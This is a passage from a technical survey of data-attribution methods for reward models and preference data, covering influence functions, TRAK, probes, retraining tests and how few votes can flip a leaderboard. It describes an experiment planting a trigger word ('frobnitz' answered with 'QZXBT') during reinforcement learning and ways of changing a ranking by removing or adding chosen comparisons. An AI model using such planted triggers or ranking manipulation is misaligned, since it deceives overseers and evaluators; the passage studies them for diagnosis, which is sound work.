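EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps more detail about the curvature within each layer. It approximates the layer's curvature matrix using two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature matrix has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two small matrices have 34 million in total. The two small matrices determine a set of directions in parameter space, and the method then measures the curvature along each direction and adds damping. It ignores curvature between layers and treats a layer's inputs as unrelated to its output gradients when choosing the directions.

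*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* was the first work to use EK-FAC for influence functions, which it applied to pretrained language models. *Usable XAI* (2024) illustrates the usual procedure, which multiplies the query's gradient by the inverse curvature once and reuses the result for every training example.

Kwon and colleagues point out that EK-FAC depends heavily on a network's architecture, which makes it awkward to apply to LoRA. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) nonetheless used it in the LoRA fine-tuning experiments in *Concept Influence*. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the inverse curvature. Their models learned from example responses rather than comparisons. Applying EK-FAC to a reward model would require accounting for the two responses in each comparison, which pass through the same layers and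 have gradients that partly cancel.

### Leaving out the curvature

The simplest approach replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, leaving only gradient similarity, the dot product of the training and validation gradients. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used it as a baseline on their reward model, where it found harmful pairs about as well as random selection.

Gradient similarity avoids solving any linear systems but still requires computing all the gradients. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, used the DPO version on a one-billion-parameter model. Scoring 5,000 training pairs against 3,000 validation pairs took almost 10 hours on one H100 GPU, including about four hours for the validation gradients.

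Two substitutes need no gradients: a pair's implicit reward margin, and the difference between the pair's loss under the current model and its loss under an auxiliary model trained on the validation set. Calculating both took five minutes, not counting the training of the auxiliary model. The correlation with gradient similarity was 0.67 for the margin on one model and 0.77 for the loss difference on another. A reward model supplies its margins directly, so using the margin would take almost no extra computation, but its correlation was measured under DPO and may be different for reward models.

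TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up gradient similarity over checkpoints saved during training:

Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)·∇V(θₜ),

where θₜ holds the parameters at checkpoint t, ηₜ is the learning rate, and V is the validation loss. Each term estimates how much one training step on the pair would lower the validation loss, so a positive score marks a helpful pair, the reverse of the sign used above. TracIn can register pairs that the finished model has already learned, because their gradients were larger at earlier checkpoints. But it ignores how later training builds on or reverses each step, and every checkpoint adds another pass through the data.

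In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) use a one-checkpoint version of the calculation during reinforcement learning. They score each response the policy generates and discard those with negative scores before updating the policy. Their experiment shows that the calculation can be done during training, but it provides little evidence about preference pairs because the training examples are individual responses with rewards.

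LESS, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024 for choosing instruction data, adapts TracIn to LoRA and to Adam, the optimizer that most developers use. Adam rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients, so the step can point in a different direction from the raw gradient. LESS applies the same rescaling to the training gradients and compresses them by random projection.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* adapted LESS to DPO. The researchers trained a rank-128 LoRA for four epochs on a random 5 percent of the data and projected each gradient down to 8,192 numbers. Scoring 378,000 pairs took 128 H100-hours, or about 1.2 GPU-seconds per pair. These scores describe the LoRA model, so a developer who applies them to the full DPO run has to assume that it would respond to the same pairs.

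### TRAK and metagradients

TRAK, by Park and colleagues, compresses gradients so heavily that the curvature becomes small enough to invert directly. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), which extends the method to image generators, explains that the compressed gradients can be stored and reused for later queries. If q is a compressed gradient and the rows of Q are the compressed gradients of all training pairs, the score is

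q_zᵀ (QᵀQ + λI)⁻¹ q_v.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, applied TRAK to reward models with half a billion parameters, compressing each gradient to 1,024 numbers. The matrix to invert then has about a million entries, so a modern computer can invert it easily. Min and colleagues kept 64 times as many numbers per gradient but used DataInf's approximate inverse. TRAK inverts its matrix exactly, but compressing hundreds of millions of gradient dimensions into 1,024 mixes many of them together.

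Driss and colleagues compared TRAK, TracIn and influence functions on about 155,000 human comparisons, using science, math and coding comparisons as the target. For each method, they removed the lowest-scoring 10 percent of pairs and retrained. The loss on held-out comparisons was 0.619 with TRAK, 0.627 with influence functions and 0.643 with TracIn. Each figure comes from one training run, so the order of TRAK and influence functions could easily change with another seed.

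The methods differed more when the researchers kept only the highest-scoring 10 percent of pairs. The preferred response was shorter in 40 percent of all the original pairs, but in 81 percent of those TracIn selected, 57 percent of those influence functions selected and 45 percent of those TRAK selected. A possible explanation is that response length is a direction many pairs share, which TracIn does not discount because it does not correct for curvature. The researchers did not test this.

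One method calculates a metagradient, the derivative of the target loss with respect to the weight of each training pair, by differentiating through the training process. It needs no Hessian and does not assume that training has reached a minimum. To limit computation, it differentiates through one segment of training at a time, usually 5 to 10 percent of the run, and adjusts the pair weights after each segment. The derivative is exact for the segment but omits the effect of the weight change on the rest of training. The final pair weights also result from many adjustments, so they are not estimates of the leave-one-out effect.

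On 77,000 pairs, metagradients took 58.3 GPU-hours and balanced compute and accuracy better than the alternatives. A version that needs less compute learns a rule with 4,609 parameters that predicts a pair's weight from embeddings (numerical summaries) of its text. The rule also improved reward models with up to seven billion parameters and worked on pairs it was not trained on. But it uses only the embeddings, so if a careful labeler and a careless one choose the same response to the same prompt, both pairs get the same weight.

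### Using activations instead of gradients

A probe is a direction in a model's internal activations that represents a behavior. Scoring a pair with a probe takes only a forward pass for each response, with no gradients. Goodfire's researchers built one for a DPO model that had begun to comply with certain harmful requests. They collected 150 prompts on which the model refused before DPO and complied afterward. For each prompt, they ran both responses through the pre-DPO model, averaged the activations over each response, and subtracted the refusal's average from the compliant answer's average. The probe is the mean of the 150 differences.

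The probe method scores a training pair by subtracting the rejected response's average activations from the preferred response's, then taking the cosine similarity between the result and the probe. A high score means the pair rewards the kind of change the probe represents. Once the probe was ready, scoring all 378,000 pairs took 12 H100-hours, less than a tenth of the time LESS took on the same data.

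Concept Influence connects probes to influence functions. Kowal and colleagues replace the validation loss with the strength of a concept in the model's activations on a test prompt. If c is the probe and a(x) is the vector of activations on prompt x, the score of training example z is

−∇[c·a(x)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

so a positive score means that the example strengthens the concept. This costs about as much as an ordinary influence function, at 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples.

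Kowal and colleagues argue that simpler probe scores are first-order approximations of this formula. Replacing H with the identity leaves

−cᵀ J_x J_zᵀ ∇ₐℓ(z),

where J_x and J_z describe how the parameters affect the activations on the test prompt and the training example, and ∇ₐℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. Replacing J_x J_zᵀ with the identity as well leaves −c·∇ₐℓ(z). The vector −∇ₐℓ(z) points toward activations that would lower the loss, so they approximate it by the activations on the training response minus those on the response the model would have written itself. Scoring with this difference took 142 seconds per 1,000 examples. Dropping the model's own response and using only the training response took 57.

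The argument explains why probe scores can resemble influence scores, but it does not bound the error. J_x J_zᵀ measures whether a parameter change that affects one input also affects the other, and treating it as the identity assumes that every training example carries over to the test prompt equally well. This weakness appeared in the experiments. Probe scores did well when the training examples and test prompts covered similar subjects. But when the training data consisted of flawed solutions to math problems and the behavior being studied was malice, the score that required the least compute sometimes failed to identify the harmful examples at all.

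These experiments used supervised fine-tuning. For preference pairs, the rejected response is a natural substitute for the model's own response, which gives the difference in activations between chosen and rejected responses that Goodfire's researchers used. The approximation is more accurate for a reward model with a frozen base and a linear scoring head, because the difference in final activations is then the gradient of the margin. If the probe is the same difference for a validation pair, the dot product of the two differences is the gradient similarity without its two factors of 1 − σ(m). This equivalence isn't guaranteed if the reward model's inner layers were also trained.

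### Retraining on subsets

Another family of methods avoids gradients by retraining the model many times. Data Shapley averages the effect of adding a pair to subsets of the other data, from very small ones to nearly the whole dataset. It handles duplicates better than the leave-one-out effect because it divides the joint effect of two identical pairs equally between them. A single random ordering of 100,000 pairs would require up to 100,000 training runs, and a reliable average needs many orderings. Kowal and colleagues consider the method too computationally demanding even for small models.

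Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels in 2022. This method trains the model on many random subsets of the data, then fits a regression that predicts the result from which pairs were included. The runs provide information about all pairs at once, but a single pair's effect must be distinguished from the noise between runs. At two GPU-hours per run, 1,000 runs would take 2,000 GPU-hours, and the regression would still have far fewer observations than pairs.

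### Costs and where the methods have been tried

The studies used different hardware, models and response lengths, so the table gives only a rough idea of the computing resources each method needs. The figures for LESS and Goodfire's probe come from the same data and can be compared directly.

| Method | Computed for each training pair | Reported cost | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | Gradient, plus a dot product for each validation pair | 100 linear systems for 8,500 pairs | Reward model |
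| DataInf | Gradient, computed twice | 28.8 hours for 100,000 pairs | Reward model |
| DataInf with compression | Gradient, computed once and stored in 256 KB | 11.1 hours plus 92 seconds for 100,000 pairs | Reward model |
| EK-FAC | Gradient, plus a dot product for each query | 1,161 seconds per 1,000 examples, plus preparation | Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning |
| Gradient similarity | Gradient | Almost 10 hours for 5,000 pairs | Reward model and DPO |
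| Margin and loss difference | Losses under two models | 5 minutes for 5,000 pairs, plus an auxiliary model | DPO |
| TracIn | Gradient at each checkpoint | One pass through the data per checkpoint | Reward model |
| LESS | Rescaled, compressed gradient at several checkpoints | 128 H100-hours for 378,000 pairs | DPO |
| TRAK | Gradient compressed to 1,024 numbers | One pass through the data per checkpoint | Reward model |
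| Metagradients | Derivative through segments of training | 58.3 GPU-hours for 77,000 pairs | Reward model |
| Probe | Difference in activations between the two responses | 12 H100-hours for 378,000 pairs | DPO |
| Concept Influence | Gradient, plus a dot product for each query | 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples, plus preparation | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Data Shapley, datamodels | Results of many training runs | Hundreds of runs or more | Mostly small models elsewhere |

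## How closely do the estimates match retraining?

Influence estimates match retraining closely for logistic regression, but often poorly for deep networks. Part of the mismatch comes from noise in the retraining, and part comes from the formula describing a different change from the one retraining makes. No published study appears to have measured the match for a reward model.

### Two tests of an influence score

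The leave-one-out test is the most direct. Researchers pick some training examples, retrain the model without each one in turn, and calculate the correlation between the estimated and measured changes. Pearson correlation compares the sizes of the changes, while Spearman correlation compares only their order, which is enough for a developer who wants a ranked list of pairs to inspect. Koh and Liang ran this test on a logistic regression model trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, and the estimates closely matched the measured changes.

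The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced, tests the removal of many examples at once. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training data.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and record the quantity of interest, such as the reward margin on one validation pair.
3. Predict that quantity for each subset from the influence scores, usually by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
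4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the recorded values.

A score of 1 means the predicted order of the subsets is exactly right, and a score near 0 means the predictions carry no information about the order.

Removing large subsets of pairs makes their effects easier to detect. Suppose that removing a typical pair changes a reward model's benchmark score by 0.0001. The standard deviation between random seeds that Melikidze and colleagues measured, 0.011, is 110 times as large, so a single retraining run would reveal almost nothing about the pair's effect. But if the training set has 100,000 pairs whose effects add up and point in unrelated directions, the scores of models trained on random halves would differ by about 0.016, more than the seed noise.

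A high LDS does not show that the score of any particular pair is accurate. The test also assumes that the effects of individual pairs add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that groups of data can have identical individual scores, and so identical predicted effects, even when their actual joint effects differ. Masking among similar pairs is one such joint effect.

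### How seed noise hides a good estimate

Even a perfect estimate of a pair's average effect can have a low correlation with retraining. If researchers average R retraining runs for each example, the highest correlation they can expect is about

1/√(1 + k²/R),

where k is the seed noise divided by the spread of the true effects. When the noise is ten times the spread, a perfect estimate has an expected correlation of 0.1 with single runs, and reaching 0.9 takes about 430 runs per example. At the ratio of 110 in the reward model example, it would take about 52,000.

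Mlodozeniec and colleagues differentiated through the whole training run of a small network that predicts the strength of concrete to estimate the effect of removing single examples. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was close to zero for single runs and approached 0.9 as they averaged over hundreds of seeds. They conclude that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". A low correlation with single runs is therefore weak evidence against an influence method, though it gives no reason to trust the method either.

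### Early tests on deep networks

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compares influence estimates with retraining in networks of increasing size. On a small network that classifies iris flowers, the Spearman correlation between the two was 0.97 with a penalty on large weights during training and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On handwritten digits, it was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network.

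The iris network was small enough for the researchers to invert its Hessian exactly, but this gave only marginally better correlations than the usual approximation.

Accuracy also depended on the examples tested. In a small digit classifier, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. It was much higher for the 100 training images with the largest scores than for 100 with low scores. If preference data behaves similarly, estimates at the top of a ranked list are more reliable than those in the middle, and estimates may be good for one validation pair but poor for another.

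In the largest test, which used ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. But the retraining was itself unreliable. To save time, Basu and colleagues trained the existing model for two more passes without the chosen image. When they did the same with every image included, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing a single image, so they recommended measuring the effects of groups instead.

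### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions in neural networks give accurate answers to a different question. They identify five reasons why an estimate differs from retraining:

- **Starting point:** The estimate adjusts the trained model, while a developer usually retrains from the original checkpoint.
- **Damping:** The constant added to the curvature keeps the parameters close to their trained values.
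- **Early stopping:** If training stopped before the loss reached a minimum, further training changes the model even when no example is missing.
- **Linearization:** The estimate extends a straight line from the current parameters.
- **Solver error:** The software only approximates the product with the inverse curvature.

The first three accounted for most of the difference on every task they tried. They built these three into a new target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For a reward model with trained parameters θ̂, it is the θ that minimizes

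(1/n) Σᵢ D(mᵢ(θ), mᵢ(θ̂)) + ε ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²,

where mᵢ is the reward margin on training pair i and ε = −1/n removes pair z. The last term is the damping. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far a prediction has moved from the trained model's. With the Bradley-Terry loss, it has the same effect as replacing each label with the trained model's own probability. If the trained model gives a labeled preference a probability of 0.8, D is smallest when the adjusted model also gives it 0.8, so the pair no longer pushes that probability toward 1. The removal of z is then the only reason for the parameters to move.

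The table shows the Pearson correlation between influence estimates and three measures of the effect of removing a handwritten digit from the training data.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
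| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each correlation comes from only 20 removals, so values between about −0.4 and 0.4 are compatible with no relationship. The high correlations in the last column show only that the software solves the modified problem accurately. The first column suggests that a developer who deletes an example and retrains often won't see the predicted change.

In these experiments, more damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but moved the PBRF further from ordinary retraining. A developer who raises the damping constant until the calculation becomes stable may therefore approximate the PBRF more accurately but learn less about what ordinary retraining would do.

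Early stopping is probably the most relevant problem for reward models, which are usually trained for only a few passes over their data. It was the largest source of disagreement in the one language model that Bae and colleagues tested, a two-layer transformer trained for ten passes.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues defend influence functions differently, by proving that, under certain assumptions, differentiating through training gives the same answer as the influence formula once training has run long enough, even if the loss has many minima. In their experiment on predicting concrete strength, the correlation between the two calculations reached 0.9 late in training. The proof requires the learning rate to shrink gradually and training to settle at a minimum, so it offers less support for using the formula on a model trained for only a few passes over the data.

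They also propose a version of the LDS that compares whole distributions of outcomes instead of averages. Using the full Hessian and treating parts of the network separately gave different results under this version, but not under the ordinary LDS. Only differentiation through training predicted how removing data would change the variation between runs. A developer who wants a reward model that comes out the same each time would need these predictions.

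### Tests on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They give three reasons: errors in approximating the inverse Hessian at this scale, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and changes in parameters that need not produce matching changes in behavior. The first reason partly conflicts with Bae and colleagues' finding that solver error is small. But Bae and colleagues worked with much smaller networks, and estimating influence in a model with billions of parameters requires much cruder approximations.

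The *DATE-LM* benchmark (2025) tests attribution methods for language models in three applications: selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and finding the source of a fact. No method was best at all three, and simple baselines that do not use attribution sometimes did well enough. The results also depended on the design of each evaluation. A method's success at selecting instruction data is therefore weak evidence that it will find harmful preference pairs.

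Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, add that removing data, reweighting it and replacing it are different interventions, and that an estimate of the effect of one does not justify using another. They describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a small pretrained model, in which removing the 10 percent of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent.

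### What researchers have tested on reward models

No published study appears to have retrained a reward model without single pairs or small groups of pairs and compared the results with influence scores. No one appears to have published an LDS for a reward model either. The available experiments retrain on much larger selections or measure something else.

Driss and colleagues retrained on only the highest-scoring pairs, using a small held-out set to decide how many to remove for each method. With TRAK scores, the loss on science, math and coding comparisons fell from about 0.68 to 0.619. The scores therefore contain useful information about a large group of pairs, but the researchers did not compare the improvement with a predicted one. The original loss was also close to 0.693, the loss of a model that gives both responses the same score, so there was plenty of room to improve. Fein and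 Aranguiz-Dias also retrained after pruning pairs in bulk, and they acknowledge having only one small dataset.

Driss and colleagues' method worked significantly worse when they differentiated through very short stretches of training, close to a single step, instead of longer segments. This suggests that some of a pair's effect develops over later steps, and gradient similarity at a single checkpoint cannot capture that part of the effect.

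Min and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compare their scores with exact influence calculations, which are infeasible for a model of their size. Even that comparison would test only the approximations within the formula, not whether the formula predicts retraining. They instead tested whether the scores helped find labels they had deliberately flipped and helped a simulated labeler imitate an expert.

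Success at these tasks shows that the ranking contains information about the kind of error in question. It doesn't show that the scores get the size of the effects right, because multiplying every score by ten would leave the ranking unchanged. If the flipped pairs all favor long responses, a score that mainly tracks length will also find many of them, even if it poorly predicts the effect of removing each one. Failure would be just as hard to interpret, since a wrong label can have almost no influence.

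Min and colleagues retrained their reward model after flipping the labels of some pairs scored as harmful. Accuracy improved significantly even when they flipped only a few labels, which supports the estimate that those pairs, as a group, were harmful. But they measured the improvement on the same kinds of validation comparisons they had used to choose the flips, and did not compare its size with a prediction.

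A proper test would be feasible on a small reward model. At two GPU-hours per run, training on 100 random subsets with five seeds each would take 1,000 GPU-hours. Researchers could use the same runs to score every attribution method.

### From the reward model to the trained policy

Predicting how a pair affects the policy is harder, because the policy generates its own training data. A full attribution would have to trace a behavior to particular responses (rollouts), and then trace their rewards to particular preference pairs.

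Some work on the first of these links tests whether the scores are useful instead of comparing them with retraining. When Shu and colleagues discarded rollouts with negative influence scores and gave more weight to those with high scores, one model's accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 62.0 to 68.4 percent. The filter also acts as a form of early stopping, so the improvement does not show that the individual scores were accurate.

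*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduces BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for evaluating attribution in reinforcement learning, and tests attribution on a behavior with a known cause. Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples introduced the association, and a bonus reward during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps then strengthened it. The experiment used no preference pairs, so it tests only the link from behavior to rollouts.

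In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without the rewarded rollouts reduced the share of test prompts that triggered the behavior by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of random rollouts made no difference.

Ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, with no reference to the behavior, picked out the rewarded rollouts about as well as the attribution methods did, and it beat every targeted method on two of the three seeds. The attribution methods had a precision of about 0.4, compared with about 0.09 by chance. The training algorithm compares rollouts for the same prompt, so a group with identical rewards produces no gradient. The bonus made rewards differ, so the steps that contained it tended to have larger gradients. Among the early steps that did produce a gradient, every method performed close to chance.

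Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each response in a new set. Each method was scored by the probability that it ranks a response with the behavior above one without it, which is 0.5 by chance. Ranking responses by their probability under the model did at least as well as any gradient method in the same set. After correcting for response probability, the direction of the gradient scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 on the three seeds. Another set of responses from the second model lowered its score from 0.62 to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from chance. A study with only one seed and one set of responses could have reported either success or failure.

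The gradient of the nonsense answer alone gave a more consistent result. On all three seeds, it had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.30 with a target gradient taken from places where the answer occurred in real responses. It did not align with a target built by placing the answer at the start of an artificial reply. Scoring individual words may therefore work better than scoring whole responses, at least when the behavior is a single word.

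## Can removing a handful of pairs change which response or model comes out ahead?

Removing a handful of votes can change which language model leads a ranking, even when nobody has tampered with the data. A reward model's preference between two responses can be just as fragile if their scores are close or if few training pairs affect those scores, but most of the evidence comes from rankings of language models.

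### Searching for the most damaging set

An influence score covers one data point at a time, but a small group might reverse a result that no single point could. Testing every group is infeasible. Even a dataset of 400 points contains more than a billion groups of four, and Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that refitting once per group would take 33 years at one second each. They propose a shortcut, the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP):

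1. Fit the model and choose a quantity, such as A's score minus B's.
2. Use influence functions to estimate how much removing each data point would lower that quantity.
3. Pick the points with the largest estimated reductions, up to a limit such as 1 percent of the data.
4. Add up their estimates to predict the effect of removing them all.
5. Remove them, refit the model and see whether the result reverses.

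One example is a trial of small loans involving about 16,500 households in Mexico. The loans appeared to lower household profits by $4.55 every two weeks, though the estimate was not statistically significant. Removing a single household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40, and removing 15 changed it to a significant gain of $7.03.

If the result reverses in step 5, the finding is certain, because the analyst has refitted the model without those points and seen the opposite result. If it does not reverse, removing some other set might still reverse it. Suppose that only ten votes in a large dataset bear on whether A beats B, and A won nine of them. The gap between their scores is ln 9, or 2.2. Removing any one of A's wins lowers the gap by an estimated 0.11, so the estimates for all nine add up to only 1.0 and predict that A stays ahead. In fact, removing all nine leaves only B's win,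 so B comes out ahead. An analyst who refits only when the estimates predict a reversal would miss this reversal.

This is another case of masking. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) found similar failures in linear regression, even with a single explanatory variable. Methods that add up separate estimates of each point's influence missed real reversals that required removing less than 1 percent of the data. A greedy search, which removes the most influential point, refits and recalculates before choosing the next, passed all their tests. Refitting after each removal takes little time for a ranking but a great deal for a large reward model.

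### How few votes decide a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, shows users answers from two anonymous language models and asks which is better. *Leaderboard Hacking*, a paper from November 2026, confirms that the site still ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang and colleagues applied AMIP to a public sample of Chatbot Arena votes and to several other datasets, including two from sports. They confirmed every reversal in the table by refitting the ranking after each removal.

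| Dataset | Judge | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
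| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The top two models on Chatbot Arena were both preview versions of GPT-4. In the two votes, the runner-up lost to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which the paper ranks 43rd and 45th (an appendix puts Vicuna 22nd). One user asked how to make Python code installable and preferred Vicuna's answer, although it broke off before the end. The other asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV and preferred a list of AI applications with little connection to C++. When the researchers showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, it judged that a typical user would have preferred GPT-4's answer each time. These unusual votes are not necessarily errors, since the two users may have had reasons that the text does not reveal.

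Removing votes at random had far less effect. Huang and colleagues ran 100 trials on each dataset, deleting a random 1 percent of the votes each time. The leader changed in 23 trials on the human-judged Chatbot Arena votes and in none on the other datasets.

Changing the top-ranked model took fewer removals with human votes than with AI votes on Chatbot Arena, but more on MT-bench, so neither type of judge produced consistently more fragile rankings.

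Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, ran a similar analysis and also needed 92 removals on the human-judged MT-bench votes, but they needed five rather than two on Chatbot Arena and 179 rather than 18 on Webdev Arena. Each figure is the size of the smallest set that a search found, so the true minimum could be lower. Because the two analyses differ tenfold on Webdev Arena, the counts are best treated as rough.

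Adding comparisons can also change which model ranks first. Oyarhoseini and colleagues did this on Chatbot Arena with nine comparisons, even though they let the higher-ranked model win each one. They chose the nine for their effect on the ranking, so it would usually take more comparisons from ordinary data collection to change the leader. But the result shows that a ranking can depend on which models are compared, as well as on which ones win.

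### Why so few votes are enough

Removing a handful of pairs can change which response or model comes out ahead mainly when the top contenders are nearly tied. Huang and colleagues deleted every match involving the runner-up on Chatbot Arena, and it then took 38 removals to change the leader. When they deleted the matches of the second- to fifth-ranked models, it took 63. The models in tenth and eleventh place were so close that removing one vote swapped them.

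MT-bench may be more robust because its judges were experts, mostly graduate students, and its 80 questions were designed to separate strong models from weak ones. It also compares only six models, while the Chatbot Arena sample has 64, so there are fewer chances for a near-tie at the top. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Noise in the votes matters as well. Broderick and colleagues show that, according to the influence estimates, removing a share α of the data can reverse a result if

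Δ/σ ≤ T(α),

where Δ is the change needed for a reversal and σ is the noise, equal to the standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of data points. T(α) depends on how the influence scores are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, T is about 0.027 when α is 1 percent. With 57,477 votes, a lead of 0.027σ amounts to 6.4 standard errors. A statistician would normally consider such a lead beyond doubt, yet removing the right 1 percent of the votes would erase it.

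Confidence intervals therefore offer limited protection against such removals. They describe how much a ranking would vary if the votes were drawn again at random, while AMIP searches for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. LMArena also publishes a ranking that treats models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap. Changing the set of models tied for first place in that version took 29 removals on Chatbot Arena, which is more than two but still only 0.05 percent of the votes.

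Collecting more votes of the same kind does not solve the problem either. A larger dataset has smaller standard errors, so reversing a given lead requires removing more votes, but about the same share of the data. Broderick and colleagues suggest keeping fragile results but treating them as less likely to hold for a somewhat different population, which for a leaderboard could mean a different group of users.

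Removing an upset also changes the ratings far more than removing an expected result. Suppose models A and B have never been compared directly, but each has been compared with a weak model, C, 100 times and won 98. The Bradley-Terry model rates A and B as equal. Removing one of A's wins lowers its estimated chance of beating B from 50 to 49.7 percent, while removing one of its two losses raises that chance to 66.7 percent.

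### Preferences close to certainty

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study this sensitivity in general. In the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons:

odds(A over B) = odds(A over C) × odds(C over B).

When a probability is near 0 or 1, a small change in it changes the odds a lot. In the paper's example, C beats B 2 percent of the time. If A beats C 98.01 percent of the time, A and B are evenly matched. If A beats C 99.99 percent of the time, the formula gives A a 99.5 percent chance of beating B (the paper gives 96 percent). Telling 98.01 percent from 99.99 percent takes hundreds of comparisons, because the two rates differ only in how often C beats A, which is rare in both cases.

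Most combinations of probabilities are less sensitive than this. If every combination of the two known probabilities were equally likely, the paper's formula implies that the inferred probability would change more than twice as fast as A's chance of beating C in about 7 percent of cases, and more than ten times as fast in 0.3 percent. Datasets with many lopsided comparisons would contain more of these sensitive cases.

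Xu and Kankanhalli also tested the idea with DPO. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. One animal beat a second in 99 percent of the examples, and the researchers varied how often the second beat a third. No example compared the first with the third. A comparatively small change in the data moved the trained model's preference between those two from near 0 to near 1. Some of the large swings fell outside the region where the theory predicts them, so the experiment supports the general pattern more than the exact formula. The researchers also measured a language model's output rather than a reward model's scores.

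### From rankings to reward models

A leaderboard has many votes for each score it estimates. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that 130 models on Chatbot Arena had played an average of more than 26,000 matches each, while a response in reward model training usually appears in only one comparison. If every response had its own score, removing that comparison would remove all the evidence about both responses. Fang and colleagues explain that a ranking also needs a chain of comparisons connecting all its items, and there is usually no such chain between responses to different prompts. A reward model avoids both problems because it uses the same parameters to score every response, so pairs from other prompts also help determine which response scores higher.

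AMIP applies directly when training adjusts only a linear head on frozen features, because the deletion formulas for rankings also hold for such a head. A developer can estimate how much removing each training pair would lower the margin between two responses, remove the pairs with the largest estimates and refit. With a penalty on large weights, the refit has one solution, whatever the random seed, so a reversal seen after refitting is as certain as one on a leaderboard.

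A rough calculation suggests how many pairs would have to be removed to reverse a preference. If a head has 4,096 weights and is trained on 100,000 pairs whose two responses get fairly similar scores from the model, then for two new responses that differ about as much as those in a typical pair, the standard error of the margin between them is about 0.4. Assuming the influence scores follow a bell curve, removing the ten pairs that most increase the margin lowers it by about 0.05, removing 100 lowers it by 0.4, and removing 1,000 lowers it by 3.4. Removing ten pairs could therefore reverse a preference of 51 to 49, but reversing one of 90 to 10 would take about 600.

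Far fewer pairs could be enough on subjects that the data barely covers. If only five pairs concern a rare drug interaction, a reward model trained without them has to score answers about it using whatever it learned from other medical questions. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on conversations between users and chatbots, reports a similar effect on a larger scale. Retraining without the data collected to teach the model when a refusal is appropriate reduced performance by 60 percent on sensitive prompts where refusing was the better response. The experiment removed a whole category of data, so it does not show how few pairs would have been enough.

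The certainty disappears when training also changes the network's inner layers. Retraining with a new random seed can reverse a close preference even when all the data is present, so a reversal after removing ten pairs may be due to chance. A convincing test would retrain several times without those ten pairs and several times without ten random ones, then compare how often the preference reverses. The dataset that Fein and Aranguiz-Dias pruned is small enough for such a test.

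Influential pairs would also be harder to spot by reading a reward model's training data than influential votes are on Chatbot Arena. Every Arena vote that Huang and colleagues removed to change the ranking involved at least one of the two models that swapped places. A pair that influences a reward model may share only one feature with the comparison it affects, for example that both set a long response against a short one.

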